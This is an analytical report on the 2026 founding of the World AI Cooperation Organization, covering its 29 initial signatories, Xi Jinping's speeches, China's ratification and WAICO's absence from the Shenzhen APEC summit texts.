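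The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, the month WAICO was founded, and discussed early findings from a scientific panel of 40 experts. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao (2026) describes AI governance as becoming centred on the UN, with regional groups contributing. The G20, for instance, planned five AI innovation centres in Africa under South Africa's presidency in 2025.

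In the same report, Yao presents WAICO as a cooperation platform for the Global South and as China's institutional contribution to fairer governance. How it would fit into this UN-centred system is less clear. Yao notes that BRICS leaders had rejected "fragmentation and duplication" in AI governance and wanted the UN at the centre. They adopted that declaration in July 2025, about three weeks before China proposed WAICO, so they were not judging it, but any member that doubted the need for a new organization could quote it. BRICS works by consensus, so a collective endorsement of WAICO would have needed the agreement of India, which held the chair in 2026 and had also signed up to Pax Silica.

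### The white paper of 17 June 2026

On 17 June, China's government presented a white paper called "More Just and Equitable Global Governance". At the press conference, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was accelerating preparations for WAICO. Xinhua's report of this, *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is one sentence long.

Wang also invited wider participation, though English accounts of his wording differ slightly. Zhao writes that China welcomed all parties "to join in promoting AI for good", under a headline about wider participation in the organization itself. Fudan University's version, in which China welcomed all parties "to join the initiative", is closer to an offer of membership than Zhao's general appeal. Neither account gives conditions for joining, so on this point China had added little to the invitation of July 2025.

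The connection with the Global Governance Initiative came mainly from the setting and the vocabulary. CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, described WAICO that day as a major step in practising multilateralism and a form of governance based on "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a long-standing Chinese formula for how countries should run international affairs. CGTN also called the organization a response to the Global South, and still described Shanghai as the tentative choice for its headquarters.

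Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, answered the question on AI governance. He called the UN the main channel and listed China's training programmes, its open-source models and its cooperation through the SCO and BRICS. He also promised that China would "explore cooperation on AI regulation" and work with others against safety risks, according to Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). Zhou does not assign any of this work to WAICO in either Xinhua's account or Zhao's. The omission is especially notable for safety, since an organization about to open would have been a natural place for such cooperation.

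### The negotiation of the agreement

The Chinese accounts from June contain almost nothing about how governments negotiated the agreement. Zhao and Fudan University report that preparations were under way, but do not give the number of rounds, the participants or the points of dispute. They also do not mention a date for the signing, which was only 29 days away. Fudan University expected preparations to "continue to move forward" in July, which gave little indication that a founding ceremony was imminent.

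The negotiations were probably further along than these accounts imply. Governments normally want to study a treaty before authorizing someone to sign it, and 29 were ready to sign by 16 July. The text was therefore likely close to final when Wang spoke, and some governments may have had a draft by the time of the May statements. But in their passages on WAICO, Russia and Pakistan referred only to China's "initiative" and did not mention a draft or talks.

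China probably wrote the first draft of the WAICO agreement, judging by the wording of the final text. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the agreement commits the organization to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", nearly the same formula that CGTN had used in June. The other signatories therefore accepted China's language for the organization's basic outlook. They may have bargained harder over voting, contributions and the status of common standards, which China had left open in July 2025 and which would determine how much influence a small member had.

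## The founding in Shanghai, ratification and the Shenzhen APEC summit, July to December 2026

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Until then no country had formally announced that it would join, according to *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting by the technology site TNW. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference and said that WAICO "has come into being in Shanghai".

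### What the countries signed

The signatories gave the organization a very broad aim, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes as promoting cooperation and global governance on AI and ensuring its "healthy, orderly development" in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi had used almost the same words in Gyeongju, and other governments have now accepted them as the purpose of a treaty.

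RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, is more specific about the work and lists three main functions: harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. "Harmonizing" standards goes further than "coordinating" them, the task Ma described in 2025, because countries can coordinate and still keep different standards. But RCC's notice is a news item, and the ministry's summary of the agreement does not use the word "harmonizing".

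Neither account covers voting, members' contributions or the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force.

### Who signed

The ministry counted 29 signatories and named six of them, including China. TNW, RCC and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) add ten more names. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

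| Region | Named signatories, 16 July | Signatories, 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

For the July ceremony, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers who are also foreign ministers, and Kazakhstan sent the deputy prime minister in charge of AI. Two weeks later, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six countries signed through their diplomats in China.

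TNW reported that the founders of 16 July included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That makes 28, so China is probably the 29th founder. If so, the 13 missing from the middle column are eight African and five Asian countries.

With the eight later signatories, the total comes to 37. On 9 November, however, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of 38 founding members, as Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, reported. China evidently counts later signatories as founders too. Guo did not name the extra country. It is more likely to be one that signed between August and early November than China itself, because Xinhua and the regional breakdown both include China in the original 29. But Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, wrote that 29 countries signed an agreement "with China",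 which would make 30 in July and 38 after the later signings.

At least nine of the SCO's ten members have signed, the same nine that endorsed its statement on AI in Tianjin. India, the tenth member, is not on any of these lists.

China has had less success in APEC. At least five of APEC's 21 economies have signed: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Russia and Vietnam. The number could be a little higher, since some of the unnamed Asian founders may belong to APEC. Thailand's leader, for instance, attended the Shanghai conference, but that doesn't show that Thailand signed. Judging by the regional breakdown, few, if any, of APEC's eight members in the Americas and Oceania were among the July founders.

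### Xi's speech of 17 July

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi made four general observations about AI before turning to WAICO. He called its founding "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South". He argued, roughly, that AI is becoming an engine of growth, so countries without it will fall further behind, and that helping them build capacity would narrow the gap and prevent "new historical injustice in AI". This is a good argument for helping developing countries, but it does not show that they need a new organization, since China could provide the help directly or through the UN.

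Xi also called for countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to form a global framework "at an early date". He had described this alignment as WAICO's work in Gyeongju, but in Shanghai he called on countries in general and didn't name an organization to do it. He urged them to recognize "the important role of the United Nations", a weaker phrase than "main channel", which Ma had used a year earlier. The change may just be a speechwriter's shorthand, but a government worried that WAICO would compete with the UN would have preferred the older phrase.

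The sharpest passage was about security. Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Ng and Chan linked this longstanding Chinese complaint to American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology.

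The complaint is hard to assess in general. The same chips can train a weather model or a weapons system, so a government may have real security reasons for a restriction that also hurts civilian users. Xi gave no test for telling a justified restriction from an overstretched one. His own doctrine of "holistic" national security is also broad, covering the economy, culture and AI. Still, the complaint is likely to appeal to governments that fear losing access to American chips, whatever they think of China's own record.

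Xi then announced what China would provide:

- Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars.
- It will develop centres for applying AI with six regional groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the SCO and BRICS.
- It will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

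The training offer is small for the number of countries it is meant to reach. Its 1,000 places a year work out to seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. That could help a ministry train some officials, but it would not create a national AI industry. The weather system may prove more useful, because it meets a specific need and outsiders can check whether 30 countries end up using it.

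Xi made all three offers in China's name, assigned none of them to WAICO, and did not make WAICO membership a condition. India belongs to the SCO and BRICS, and the Philippines to ASEAN, so both could presumably use the new centres even though they have joined the American-led Pax Silica. WAICO membership adds a say in the organization's decisions.

### Guterres's support and the members' reasons

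UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported. He said every nation needs "a seat at the table".

The Secretary-General's presence helped China, since it is difficult to portray an organization as a rival to the UN when the head of the UN attends its founding. But he does not speak for the member states, and his argument supports wide participation more than WAICO itself. The UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance already offered every member state a seat. When it met the week before, according to TNW, the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

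Members gave mostly general reasons for joining. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that joining reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry also praised WAICO's aim in nearly the same words as the agreement. In Xinhua's account, it did not mention any training, equipment or funding that Ethiopia expected to receive.

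President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, an early supporter, had more ambitious hopes for WAICO. Xinhua reported that he thought it could become "a leading international institution shaping the future of global AI". Joining such an institution early could give a middle-sized country influence that it would not have in talks among the largest AI powers. Ethiopia could benefit even if WAICO only ran courses, but Tokayev's hope depends on it doing serious work on rules and standards.

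An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters, in comments that TNW repeated, that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through AI capacity building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". The membership list is consistent with this. Indonesia and Laos signed on 16 July, and Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

### A body outside the UN, without Western members

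China Economic Review, summarizing the Chinese magazine Caixin, described WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". This is legally a fair description. The practical danger is that governments could choose between WAICO and the UN on global rules, using whichever suited them and ignoring the other.

China responded with Ma's promise that WAICO would complement the UN, backed by the agreement's reference to the UN Charter. But that reference concerns aims and does not by itself give UN bodies any control over what WAICO does. A formal agreement between the two organizations would be a stronger assurance, as would a rule that WAICO sends its proposed standards to the UN and its agencies.

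Analysts cited by TNW described WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process. None of the 24 signatories in the table belongs to the EU or the G7. This matters little for capacity building but much more for any attempt to limit the risks of the most powerful models, many of which American companies build.

The membership is more varied than the phrase "outside Western frameworks" suggests. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies with their own interests and are hard to dismiss as Chinese clients. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership and would have to apply the EU's AI Act if they joined, so they have reason to resist any WAICO rule that conflicts with it.

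On 9 November, Guo told reporters that China welcomed more countries to join. The invitation is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks China wants to limit membership, but it does not explain why Western governments have stayed away.

### Ratification

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. Xinhua published the full text of the decision, a single sentence with no reservations.

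Guo presented the ratification as evidence of China's "sincere willingness and firm commitment" as the organization's initiator and host. He did not mention ratification by any other country. Ratifying early made sense for China, since other governments could hardly be expected to ratify quickly if the host had not. It was also easy, because China had proposed the organization and presumably shaped the text.

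The agreement was probably not yet in force in early November. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty takes effect as its text provides or, if the text is silent, once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Agreements that found international organizations usually require a certain number of ratifications, and China's alone would be enough only if the threshold were unusually low. According to Yicai, Guo also still spoke of the organization's "preparation" (筹建) and of efforts to make it operational.

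Guo expected WAICO to concentrate on "practical cooperation and capacity building" for the Global South, and mentioned a fair system of global governance as a more distant goal. This programme is more modest than the one Xi described in Gyeongju, which put governance rules and technical standards first, and more realistic for an organization with one known ratification and no Western members.

### The Shenzhen summit

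Twelve days after the ratification, Xi hosted the leaders of the APEC economies in Shenzhen. Most of those economies had not joined WAICO. Xi did not mention the organization in his remarks to the leaders on 19 November, as the full Chinese text shows.

Xi began his address to business leaders the day before, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), with weak growth, "rampant" protectionism and the rapid pace of emerging technologies. On 19 November, he also discussed AI in economic terms. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and placed them under innovation, one of four "pillars" of an Asia-Pacific community. He asked for better digital infrastructure, secure cross-border data flows and the broad use of AI in industry.

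In Gyeongju, Xi had called for AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", proposed cooperation on governance rules and offered to help narrow the AI divide. He mentioned none of this when he discussed AI in Shenzhen. He also did not repeat his July attack on "overstretching" national security, and asked only for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology.

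Xi did announce other institutions. In the Chinese text, he promised a research centre in Shenzhen, $20 million for APEC projects, and new cooperation bodies for digital technology, cross-border data flows, clean energy and small businesses. He was therefore willing to promote Chinese-led institutions at the summit, including one for digital technology, but he tied them to APEC's work.

The texts the leaders adopted contain even less about AI than those from Gyeongju. In the Shenzhen Outlook, APEC (2026) commended the five-year AI Initiative that members had agreed on a year earlier. The term "AI" appears nowhere else in the innovation section of the English text, which otherwise refers to "digital and emerging technologies". The leaders encourage economies to deal with data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of such technologies, but propose no common rules for AI.

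In the Chinese version, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the sentence on misuse refers to "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" (人工智能和其他新兴技术), while the English has only the general phrase. The difference suggests that some members preferred to keep AI out of the English text, though it could also be a translator's choice. Neither version mentions WAICO.

A second text, the APEC (2026) statement on digital and emerging technologies, deals with jobs, skills and help for small businesses. It too names AI only in the title of the AI Initiative, and it does not mention WAICO. The leaders assigned follow-up to APEC's working group on human resources, an unlikely place to discuss global AI governance.

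As in Gyeongju, the consensus requirement is enough to explain why the joint texts do not mention WAICO. But Xi did not need anyone's consent to mention WAICO in his own remarks, and a year earlier he had promoted it in front of the American treasury secretary.

Xi may have thought the subject closed, since the organization was still a proposal when he presented it in Gyeongju in 2025 and had 38 founding members by November 2026. Yet Guo had invited more countries to join only ten days before the Shenzhen summit, and up to 16 APEC economies had still not signed. The summit's economic agenda is a better explanation, since it fits everything Xi said about AI there, but it cannot be the whole explanation because APEC was just as much an economic forum in 2025.

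Xi's role had changed more than the agenda had. He was a guest in Gyeongju, and Trump had already flown home. In Shenzhen he was the chair and had to get 21 economies to agree on a text. Trump was there, as was Putin, according to China.org.cn, a state news site. Xi and Trump had also agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. Promoting an organization whose governance role Washington rejects would have risked some goodwill and probably gained few signatures. This is an inference from the circumstances, but it would explain both the softer language on national security and the silence on WAICO.

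Vietnam, which signed the WAICO agreement in July, will host APEC in 2027. It could put WAICO on the agenda, but would need the same consensus to get it into the leaders' declaration.
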